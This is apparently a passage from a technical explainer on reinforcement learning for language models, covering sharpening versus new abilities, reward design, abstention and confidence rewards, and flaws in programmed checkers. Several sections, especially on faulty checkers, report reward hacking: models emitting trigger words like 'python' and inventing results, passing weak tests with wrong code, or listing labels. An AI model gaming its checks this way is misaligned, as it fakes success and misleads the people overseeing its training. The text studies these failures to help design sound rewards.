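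Imitation does not always cause forgetting. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, eight passes through the mathematics solutions raised Qwen3-14B's instruction-following score from 64.2% to 68.9%. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found the more common pattern in a model of 1 billion parameters. Imitation lowered its average score on six non-mathematics benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reward training barely changed it. The experiments differ in both model size and the kind of demonstration, so they do not show which one protects old abilities.

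### Sharpening or new abilities

Reward training can make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, which researchers call sharpening, or it can lead to solutions that the starting model would essentially never write. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts before training and 60% afterwards has been sharpened, though a user would see a new ability. Pass@k at a large k helps to distinguish the two cases, because a solution with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts.

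Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. On six mathematics benchmarks, the reward-trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The pattern was similar for programming and visual reasoning.

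The reward-trained models had become more reliable but could solve fewer problems in total. This can happen because training on one set of problems changes how a model approaches all of them. If a common approach usually works, training makes it more common, and the model may stop trying a rarer approach that another problem needs. Yue and colleagues conclude that the abilities of current reward-trained models come from the base model and are limited by it. By contrast, they found that imitating a stronger teacher could extend the range of problems a model solves.

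Lucky guesses complicate such comparisons. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A model whose answers vary more has more chances to be lucky. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 grade-school problems and to 5 of 6 AIME problems, with one ambiguous AIME case excluded. These checks suggest that luck does not explain most of the result, but they cover very few hard problems. Guessing is much less of a concern for programs, which must pass a whole set of tests.

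The pattern also appears in tasks where a model uses tools over several turns. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models of 3 to 35 billion parameters with the finished models developers made from them. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B solved more than 85% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56% for the finished version. Further training had made the model more consistent in both its successes and its failures.

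| WebShop tasks, 128 attempts each | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The researchers also defined a "sharpening tax", which is positive when extra attempts help a model less after further training than before. The tax was positive at 128 attempts in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. A model that succeeds early has less to gain from more attempts, so a positive tax does not by itself mean that the finished model solves fewer tasks.

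These results reflect whole training recipes, most of which are not public, so reward training may not have caused all of the loss of coverage. Oh and colleagues also gave the base models a simple aid for calling tools and turned off extended reasoning in the finished models that had it. In a separate experiment, they trained agents with reward alone and varied the sampling temperature with each task's difficulty. These agents had higher single-attempt accuracy and solved more tasks over many attempts than agents trained at a fixed temperature. The loss of coverage therefore results partly from how developers sample during training.

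### Reward training without prior imitation

Bansal and colleagues argue that sharpening comes from the imitation that usually precedes reward training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then applied reward training on grade-school mathematics directly to some copies, and trained others to imitate solutions first. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct reward training raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs at this stage failed. By 10 billion tokens, it matched imitation followed by reward training.

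Reward training alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When imitation came first, it raised pass@32, and reward training then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The researchers suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same problems during imitation, so it had little left to discover during reward training.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reward training directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still found sharpening. The choice of k probably explains some of the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues stopped at k = 32, while the base models in the earlier experiments often needed more attempts than that to overtake the reward-trained models. Qwen's base models may also have learned from many worked solutions during pretraining, which could have a similar effect to imitation.

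A model that imitated all of the dataset's varied solutions, about 23 per problem, had better coverage (higher pass@8 and pass@32) than one trained by reward. With one solution per problem, averaging the imitation and reward updates at every step gave the best pass@32. This combination also preserved abilities outside mathematics, but its pass@1 was lower than that of either method alone.

Direct reward training was less effective on harder competition problems. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores but did not increase the gain from reward training. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased that gain substantially. Reward training depended heavily on what the model could already produce, both here and in the experiment described earlier, in which Clay and colleagues planted a quotation in a model.

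### Longer training

Another reply to the sharpening claim is that most experiments stop too early. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) cite *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reported that prolonged reward training can expand the range of problems a model solves. Their own experiments give this view limited support. A short run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct mainly taught the model to use the required answer format, which it did 53% of the time, up from 9%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. After the scores had apparently levelled off, 2,000 more steps raised that accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

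This is a real improvement in reasoning, but the base model might have found the same answers with more attempts. In a related model, Du and colleagues found 29 grade-school problems that the base version got wrong and the reward-trained version got right. The base version solved all 29 within 64 attempts. These problems were easy, though, since the base version had failed them only in a single attempt using the most probable token at each step, and 23.5% of its randomly sampled attempts succeeded. Harder problems would better test whether reward training lets a model solve ones that its base version cannot.

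### A small share of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which choices make a reward-trained model better. On 120 AIME problems, reward training had raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers ran both models on the same text, sampling from the base model when both had the same most probable next token and using the reward-trained model's choice when they did not. They used the reward-trained model for about 4% of tokens, and this combined method reached a pass@1 of 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the improvement.

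A few tokens can have a large effect because every later token depends on them. The combined responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the reward-trained model did, recovered 35% of the improvement with no further help. But fixed rules for inserting "Wait", a word that often introduces a check, reduced accuracy to 4.5%. The reward-trained model's advantage therefore depended on the context of each choice.

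The combination also kept more of the base model's variety than the reward-trained model did. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the combination 9.7 and the reward-trained model 3.2.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Reward-trained model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
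| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

With 256 attempts, the combination of the base and reward-trained models solved significantly more problems than the reward-trained model alone. It also solved more than the base model, but that difference was not statistically significant. Randomly choosing one of the two models for each whole response did not have the same benefit. Most of the gain in accuracy is therefore possible without the loss of variety, although running both models at every step takes a lot of computation.

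The table also shows how much the choice of k matters. This reward-trained model, which had no prior imitation, had an advantage at 64 attempts that would suggest training had expanded its abilities, but the advantage was gone at 256. Zhang and colleagues note that their experiment does not establish whether reward training creates new solutions, since no finite number of attempts can show everything a model could write.

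### From small experiments to frontier models

The main experiments on coverage used different models and preparation.

| Study | Parameters | Imitation before reward training | Attempts per problem | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, mathematics | 7–32 billion | No | Up to 1,024 | Lower at large k |
| Bansal and colleagues, direct | 1 billion | No | Up to 32 | Higher |
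| Bansal and colleagues, usual order | 1 billion | Yes | Up to 32 | Slightly lower after the reward stage |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 and 8 billion | No | Up to 256 | Higher at first, then level or slightly lower |
| Oh and colleagues | 3–35 billion | Not public | Up to 128 | Lower in most cases |

None of these models is close to the size of a frontier model. Where the reward is public, it is mainly based on the final answer, so a model learns almost nothing from a problem it never solves. In Clay and colleagues' experiment, partial credit for intermediate steps helped far more on an AIME problem than a reward for the final answer alone. A limit found with sparse rewards may therefore not hold when training also rewards partial progress.

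Frontier models have since proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. Nobody had those proofs to show them, so the models can do more than copy known solutions. But they go through several stages of training and often use a great deal of computation on a single problem, so it is impossible to tell from the proofs alone how much each stage contributed.

Sharpening may be enough to produce even results like these. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps in a row, and a base model gets each one right half of the time. It would complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raised the success rate of each step to 90%, the model would complete the proof in about 12% of attempts. The base model could already do each step, but it would be very unlikely to complete the whole proof in any ordinary number of attempts. For long problems, whether training has made a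 model more capable or only more reliable therefore depends on how many attempts we count.

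## Turning a requirement into a reward

Most of the experiments described so far used tasks with a ready-made reward, such as mathematics problems with known answers. For other tasks, developers first have to turn what people need into a number. They state the requirement, choose observable criteria, measure them, combine the measurements and choose the prompts to train on.

### From the median function to a number

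Each of these steps can lose part of the requirement.

| Step | Choice for the median prompt | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirement | Return the correct median of any non-empty list | Empty lists, the only difference between A and C |
| Choose observable criteria | Correct answers on the known lists | All other lists, so D looks as good as A |
| Measure them | Compare each answer with the stored one, digit by digit | Tolerance for harmless rounding |
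| Combine the measurements | Take the share of tests passed | Which tests failed |
| Choose the prompts | Ask only for the median of three sensor readings | Lists of even length, so B looks as good as A |

The reward depends on how closely a program's answer must match the correct one. For the list [0.1, 0.2], ordinary computer arithmetic gives a median of 0.15000000000000002, so an exact comparison with 0.15 marks program A wrong. Allowing a small difference fixes this, but a tolerance of 0.5 is too large because it would accept B's answer of 3 where the median is 2.5.

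Scoring a program by the share of tests it passes also overrates B. If four of the five tests use lists of odd length, B scores 0.8 although it fails on half of all list lengths. Requiring a program to pass every test reduces B's score to 0, but then a program with one small mistake scores no better than one that does not run.

Later steps cannot restore what earlier ones lost. Extra tests will not distinguish A from C if the stated requirement leaves out empty lists, and no formula can distinguish A from D using results from the known lists alone. Some losses are also harder to notice than others. A developer will probably investigate when the rounding problem gives a good program a low score, but D's high score looks like success.

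### Sums, gates and constraints

Users may also want the program to have clear variable names, a description, type labels and a usage example. A weighted sum could give 1 point for passing the tests and 0.3 for each of these presentation criteria. A gated reward gives the same points, but only to programs that pass the tests.

| Program | Passes the tests | Presentation criteria met | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
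|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | Yes | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A, well presented | Yes | 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| B, plain | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, well presented | No | 4 | 1.2 | 0 |

Under the sum, B's presentation bonuses outweigh the penalty for its wrong answers, so B scores higher than the plain version of A. Cutting each bonus to 0.2 would put every correct program above every wrong one, but a model that cannot yet write a correct program could still raise its reward through presentation alone. Both schemes rank the well-presented A first, so they differ mainly in what a model learns from them when it rarely produces such a program.

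Verma ran into this problem with the search agent. The reward was a score for overlap with the correct answer, plus a bonus for answers that the retrieved text supported, minus penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. Between about step 500 and step 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 while the share of held-out questions answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, and doubling the maximum response length did not prevent another collapse.

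Verma then multiplied the four extra terms by a gate that is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for one with half the possible overlap and 0.73 for a perfect one. According to Verma, this stopped the exploitation. In a later comparison, a run without the gate did worse but did not collapse, so the gate may improve training without being essential to it. Because the gate is smooth, nearly correct answers get part of the bonus. Verma argues that it has to be smooth to keep the reward differentiable, but a policy gradient does not require a differentiable reward.

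Gates also have drawbacks. When almost every answer is wrong, a gate withholds almost all of the extra guidance. Verma's gate also cancels the penalties on wrong answers, so a failed attempt with forty searches scores the same as one with two.

A constraint sets a limit that must be met, however well an output scores on other criteria. For example, a program might have to finish within one second, with no extra reward for being faster. Training often enforces such a limit only on average, by raising the penalty while the model breaks the limit too often and lowering it afterwards, so individual outputs can still break it.

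*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when one criterion is much easier to meet than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of their weights. In the paper's experiments, granting the easy reward only when the hard one reached a threshold worked better than increasing the hard one's weight.

### What group normalisation does to a sum

Weights may have so little effect partly because of group normalisation, the step in which GRPO turns a group's rewards into advantages. If all eight programs in a group fail the tests and four of them include a description worth 0.3, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.15, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if a description were worth 0.001 or 100, or if half the programs passed the tests and nothing else differed. The weights change the size of the advantages only in groups with at least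 three different total rewards.

Adding rewards before normalising also hides how many criteria an output met. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a group has two outputs and two pass-or-fail criteria. If one output meets neither criterion, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it meets one or both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that outputs with the same total always get the same advantage, whatever individual rewards make up that total. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that a criterion whose scores vary widely can dominate the sum even when the others have substantial weight.

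GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then rescales the sums across the whole batch. In the two-output example, before the final rescaling, meeting both criteria earns twice the advantage of meeting one. GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both correctness and format across five runs on a tool-use task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

However, normalising each reward separately also changes the rewards' weights. If seven of eight programs have a description and four of eight pass the tests, the gap in advantage between success and failure is 3.0 for the description and 2.0 for the tests, so the less important criterion counts for more. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly and that conflicting rewards still interfere with each other.

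### Rewards for steps

Developers also choose when the model receives a reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines an outcome reward as zero for every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole output. A step-level reward, or process reward, gives a score at the end of each reasoning step.

Process rewards help a model learn from the good steps in a failed attempt. They can also catch faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. But someone has to define the steps and judge them, and a fixed list of steps can penalise valid methods that its writers did not consider. For example, a reward for sorting would count against methods that find a median without sorting all the numbers.

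Process rewards can change which output earns the most reward. If each correct step earns 0.2 and a working program earns 1, a correct solution in four steps earns 1.8, while a solution with ten trivial but correct steps that ends in a program that doesn't work earns 2.0.

### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this side effect in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state. Each move then earns an extra reward:

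extra reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

The discount factor γ determines how much less later rewards count, and for text it is usually 1. A state is the prompt plus everything written so far. When the extra rewards are added up over a whole output with γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel and leave Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the potential at the end is always zero, the total is −Φ(start), which is the same for every output to that prompt. The extra rewards therefore cannot change which output is best.

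A natural potential for the median task is the chance that the finished program will pass the tests, as an accurate value model would predict it. It starts at 0.60.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared opening line | 0 | 0 |
| Code for lists of even length | +0.40, as Φ rises to 1 | −0.60, as Φ falls to 0 |
| End of the program | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Total | +0.40 | −0.60 |

The reward at the last step combines the outcome reward with the change in Φ as it goes back to zero. A's total reward is still exactly 1 point higher than B's, but the difference now appears at the tokens that caused it.

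Ng, Harada and Russell discuss an earlier bicycle-riding agent that learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away. With a potential-based reward, moving away subtracts as much as approaching added, so circling yields no net reward.

The guarantee fails when the potentials do not cancel. This happens if developers reward increases in potential but ignore decreases, or if they normalise the rewards for different steps separately. It can also happen when a token limit cuts off an unfinished program. If Φ is 0.90 at that point and training does not reset it to zero, the program still gets a total of 0.30, close to A's 0.40.

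Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the best policy under the written reward. D remains as good as A, and limited training may not find the best policy. Potential-based shaping also has no effect in ordinary GRPO, which gives each output a single score. Shaping adds the same total to every output for a given prompt, so subtracting the group's mean removes it.

### Grading answers under uncertainty

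Factual questions are a complete example of turning a requirement into a reward. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing a birth date with a 2% chance of being right earns 0.02 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Any guess that has some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

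They propose stating a confidence target t in the prompt. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer is right with probability q, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t.

| Target t | Cost of an error | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
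| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

At t = 0.75, a model that is 60% sure should abstain and one that is 80% sure should answer.

OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any t between 0 and 1 fits that ranking, so the ranking does not determine the reward. The right value of t depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how much weight a lift can carry.

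Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple safeguard under different scoring rules. Four frontier models answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if their answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so ranking models by accuracy would discourage its use. But it also reduced errors from about 28% of questions to 9%, and when each error lost 1 point, the model's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. When the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

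### Training models to abstain

These experiments changed how researchers score finished models, but the same scores can serve as training rewards. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold at 50%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes the penalty adjustable and suggests 100 for medical diagnosis, which corresponds to a threshold of 99%. However, each penalty requires training a separate model.

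An earlier attempt to train one model for all targets failed. The model's error rate hardly changed with the target in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to group normalisation. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each error −0.58, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. If training only subtracts the group's mean reward, the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25 with a penalty of 1, and +6.75 and −2.25 with a penalty of 9. Most groups in the paper's training runs contained only one or two different rewards, so most of the information about the target was lost.

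The researchers removed the division by the standard deviation. Very high targets then produced huge penalties and unstable training, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards at high targets. This does not move the threshold, because it multiplies the rewards for right answers and the penalties for errors by the same factor.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Restoring the division made the model unresponsive to the target again, which strongly supports the explanation.

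The model still missed the highest target, and it did worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, its accuracy fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 39 for a model trained only on correctness. It abstained more often, but most of its answers were still wrong.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence c and let the user decide whether to rely on the answer. To derive a suitable reward, first multiply the earlier scores by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and an error costs t. The user accepts the answer whenever t is below c. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, the score is c − c²/2 for a right answer and −c²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives

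reward if right = 1 − (1 − c)², reward if wrong = −c²

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives confidence rewards by averaging in this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes RLCR, a method that uses the same formula, written as correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence.

A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if it reports a confidence of 0.6, but 0.20 if it reports certainty. A model that reports its true probability q of being right has an expected reward of q², so it also gains by becoming more accurate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, a model still cannot increase its expected reward by misreporting its confidence when some targets are given more weight than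 others.

A logarithmic penalty also favours honest reporting of confidence, but it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. If a model is 50% sure of its answer and reports that, its expected reward is 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets 0. With the squared penalty, the honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.25.

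He and colleagues compared RLCR with their own method using a score that rewards correct answers and penalises errors according to the target. RLCR scored higher with 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214) and lower with 30 billion (0.236 against 0.261). The RLCR model they tested reported confidence only in steps of 0.1, which limits how precisely users can set a threshold.

Rewards that allow abstention can also stop a model from learning. If the model is right 30% of the time early in training and the target is 0.75, abstaining is its best choice. Once it abstains in every sample, all rewards and advantages are zero, even if practice would have made it 90% accurate. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse and presents it as a caveat to the scoring that Kalai et al. recommend. He et al. set the target to 0 for about 10% of training examples,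 which may have helped by keeping some answers in the samples.

### The written reward as evidence

All of these methods optimise the written reward as it stands. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat it as evidence of what its designers meant. In their example, designers write a reward for a robot that has to reach a target across grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward does not mention because there was none in the places the designers had in mind. The robot applies Bayes' rule:

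P(true reward | written reward, setting) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, setting) × P(true reward)

The first factor on the right represents the assumption that designers usually write rewards that produce good behaviour in the setting they are considering. In a setting without lava, designers who want the robot to avoid lava would write the same reward as designers who do not care. The written reward is therefore no evidence that lava is safe, so a robot that plans for the worst plausible case goes around it.

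The median tests leave a similar uncertainty, because designers who want correct medians for all lists could write the same tests as designers who want only the stored answers. A satisfies both groups and D satisfies only the second, so a cautious model would choose A.

Inverse reward design needs a set of possible true rewards and an initial probability for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds, where such a set is manageable, but there is no comparable list of everything a person might want from a language model. The method also assumes that designers wrote a reward that works in the setting they considered. If one of the median tests contained a wrong answer, the model could treat that answer as evidence of what the designers wanted.

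## Rewards computed by a program

A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes without a person or model judging the individual output. The score from the median tests is one example. Such rewards take few resources to compute, and many developers have assumed that they are hard to exploit.

### What a pass certifies

For a mathematics problem, the checker usually extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with an answer key. Software tests run a program on chosen inputs. A compiler checks that a program follows the grammar of its language and, in many languages, that it combines types of data correctly. A proof checker such as Lean checks that each step of a formal proof follows by the rules of logic.

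| Checker | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer agrees with the answer key | Whether the key is right and the reasoning is sound |
| Software tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | All other inputs |
| Compiler | The program is well formed | Whether it does the right thing |
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement expresses the intended problem |

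All four median programs could compile, and A, C and D pass the known tests. A proof that a program returns the correct median of every non-empty list would exclude both B and D, but someone would first have to define "median" formally and correctly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an audit of five collections of formal mathematics problems. The auditors reported 4,833 faults, including trivially true statements and others that nobody could prove.

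### From Tülu 3 to current practice

The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from Tülu 3, a 2024 training recipe that replaced the learned reward model with a programmed check. DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular in 2025 by combining it with GRPO, and used rule-based rewards partly to limit reward hacking. Most open reasoning models now use verifiable rewards, and some recipes, such as Rufus-Air, also use human preferences to improve open-ended responses.

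### How often checkers are wrong

A checker can reject a good output, which is a false negative, or accept a bad one, which is a false positive. Most errors made by answer matchers are false negatives. For example, a checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". *TinyV* (2025) traces most such rejections to ordinary words in the response or the key.

Gupta and Joshi collect measurements of how accurate rule-based checkers are. When the checkers accepted a mathematics answer, they were right at least 99% of the time, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of correct answers. Acceptance rates also depended heavily on the checker's settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the answer key.

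One remedy is to recheck only the answers the program rejects. *TinyV* does this with a small language model, which raised accuracy after training by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points and made each training step 6% slower. The small model can itself accept wrong answers, and Gupta and Joshi note that the rate of these false positives is unreported.

Software tests more often accept bad outputs, because a program can fail on inputs that no test covers. Expanding the tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by a factor of 80 lowered measured pass@k by as much as 29%. For 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an automated search found a code change that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. The search also succeeded on at least 25% of tasks in R2E-Gym, a collection built for training.

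Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. Five engineers then examined each flagged task, forming a view from the instructions, tests and reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34% of the benchmark, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. Some tests rejected correct solutions by enforcing details that the instructions never mentioned, and others let incomplete solutions pass.

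Developers can audit training tasks in the same way before a run. In one study, 16 sampled programs per task were enough to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the problem. The repairs also need checking, since in another study 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution.

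### Random errors

Suppose a checker accepts a bad output with probability a and rejects a good one with probability b, regardless of anything else about the output. A good output then has an average reward of 1 − b and a bad one has an average reward of a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

With a perfect checker, J is 1. In the median example, 60% of programs pass, so good programs have an advantage of +0.40 and bad ones −0.60. If a and b are both 0.2, the mean reward is 0.56 and the average advantages shrink to +0.24 and −0.36, which is 60% of their former size. J is also 0.6. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a further factor.)

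*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors slow learning when J is positive, stop it when J is zero and reverse it when J is negative. Its experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with random errors in the reward. The model's accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the error-free run's at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, although the confidence intervals allow larger losses.

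J does not explain every result. In another study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed, even though J was 0.4 and the theory therefore predicts only slower learning.

Wrong answer keys do more damage when they match the model's own mistakes, because training then rewards the errors the model already tends to make. In one experiment, such errors lowered average mathematics accuracy by 1.5 points when they affected 10% of the keys and by 9.8 points when they affected all of them. A correction for random errors failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rate, and only rechecking the keys helped.

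### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately introduced errors into a checker and trained Qwen and OLMo models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They knew the right answers, so they could track true accuracy as well as reward. With an error-free checker, accuracy reached 85.6%.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
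|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula format | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Levelled off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Levelled off at 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Fell to 0.6% |

In the first case, the model stopped using the format and then learned normally. With "Certainly", it added the word but otherwise kept its working, which was mostly correct. With "python", it wrote code-like text and made up the result of running it. These responses earned full reward whatever number they contained, so training did not correct the invented results.

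These outcomes depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much more reward the trigger earned than the model's other responses. The checker's initial error rate did not predict them, and training could collapse even when false positives were very rare at first. When the trigger word worked only half of the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

For the same reason, a loophole should be most dangerous on hard problems. In the median example, D has an advantage of only +0.40, because honest programs often pass too. If honest programs passed 2% of the time, D's advantage would be close to +1.

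Faulty tests do not always lead to exploitation. In one study, a programming benchmark's weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on stricter tests barely changed and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. By contrast, models trained on a logic task learned to list the expected labels instead of finding the rule behind them, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard problems. The checker for that task looked only at the labels, so listing them was an easy way to pass.

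A second set of tests not used in the reward can distinguish these cases, because exploitation raises the reward while performance on those tests stalls or falls. Correcting the problem during training is harder. When Egashira and colleagues used a faultless checker at every tenth step, models that had levelled off too low eventually learned the task. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

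*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that language models used to judge answers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit in training. It recommends rules wherever they work well, and a combination of rules and a model elsewhere.

### A proved specification that rules out almost nothing

A formal specification describes in logic what a program does, and a verifier can prove that the program satisfies it. Such a proof covers every input, but it can still be a poor reward if the specification is weak. For example, median programs A and B both satisfy the specification "the result lies between the smallest and largest numbers in the list", so a reward for proving it would not distinguish them. The specification "true" is weaker still, because every program satisfies it.

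A specification is sound if it allows everything the program can do, and complete if it allows nothing else. Verification establishes only soundness. A model rewarded for verified specifications can therefore earn the reward by writing empty ones, which are sound because they allow everything.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for completeness in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A language model proposes inputs, the program runs on them, and the model then suggests wrong outputs. A good specification should reject each pair of an input and a wrong output.

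One example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 for an empty list. A weak specification requires a non-empty list and a result at least as large as every element. A stronger one also requires the result to be in the list.

| Input | Real output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | Allows it | Rejects it |
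| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | Allows it | Rejects it |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | Allows it | Allows it |

The reward gives 0.05 for usable output, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for verification and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs the specification rejects. The weak specification therefore earns 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875. To reach 1, the model must also cover the empty list. Trivially true specifications earn nothing, and neither do attempts to change the program or assume what needs proof.

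Huang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 232 longer programs, with eight attempts at each. Compared with imitation alone, training with this reward raised the share of programs with a verified specification from 11.2% to 16.8%, and the share of wrong outputs rejected from 21.4% to 27.0%. The corresponding figures were 14.2% and 20.0% for an alternative reward, which gave full marks to any specification provably at least as strong as a reference. The references could be weak, and for one search program the reference rejected only two of eight wrong outputs.

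Both parts of the reward were necessary. When the researchers trained a smaller model without the reward for verification, it rejected more wrong outputs but verified fewer programs than it had after imitation alone.

The wrong outputs are those that differ from the program's, and the program may itself have a bug. For median program B, a complete specification would require the answer 3 for [1, 3, 2, 5] and reject the true median, 2.5. SpecRL rewards an accurate description of what a program does, so someone still has to compare that description with what users need.

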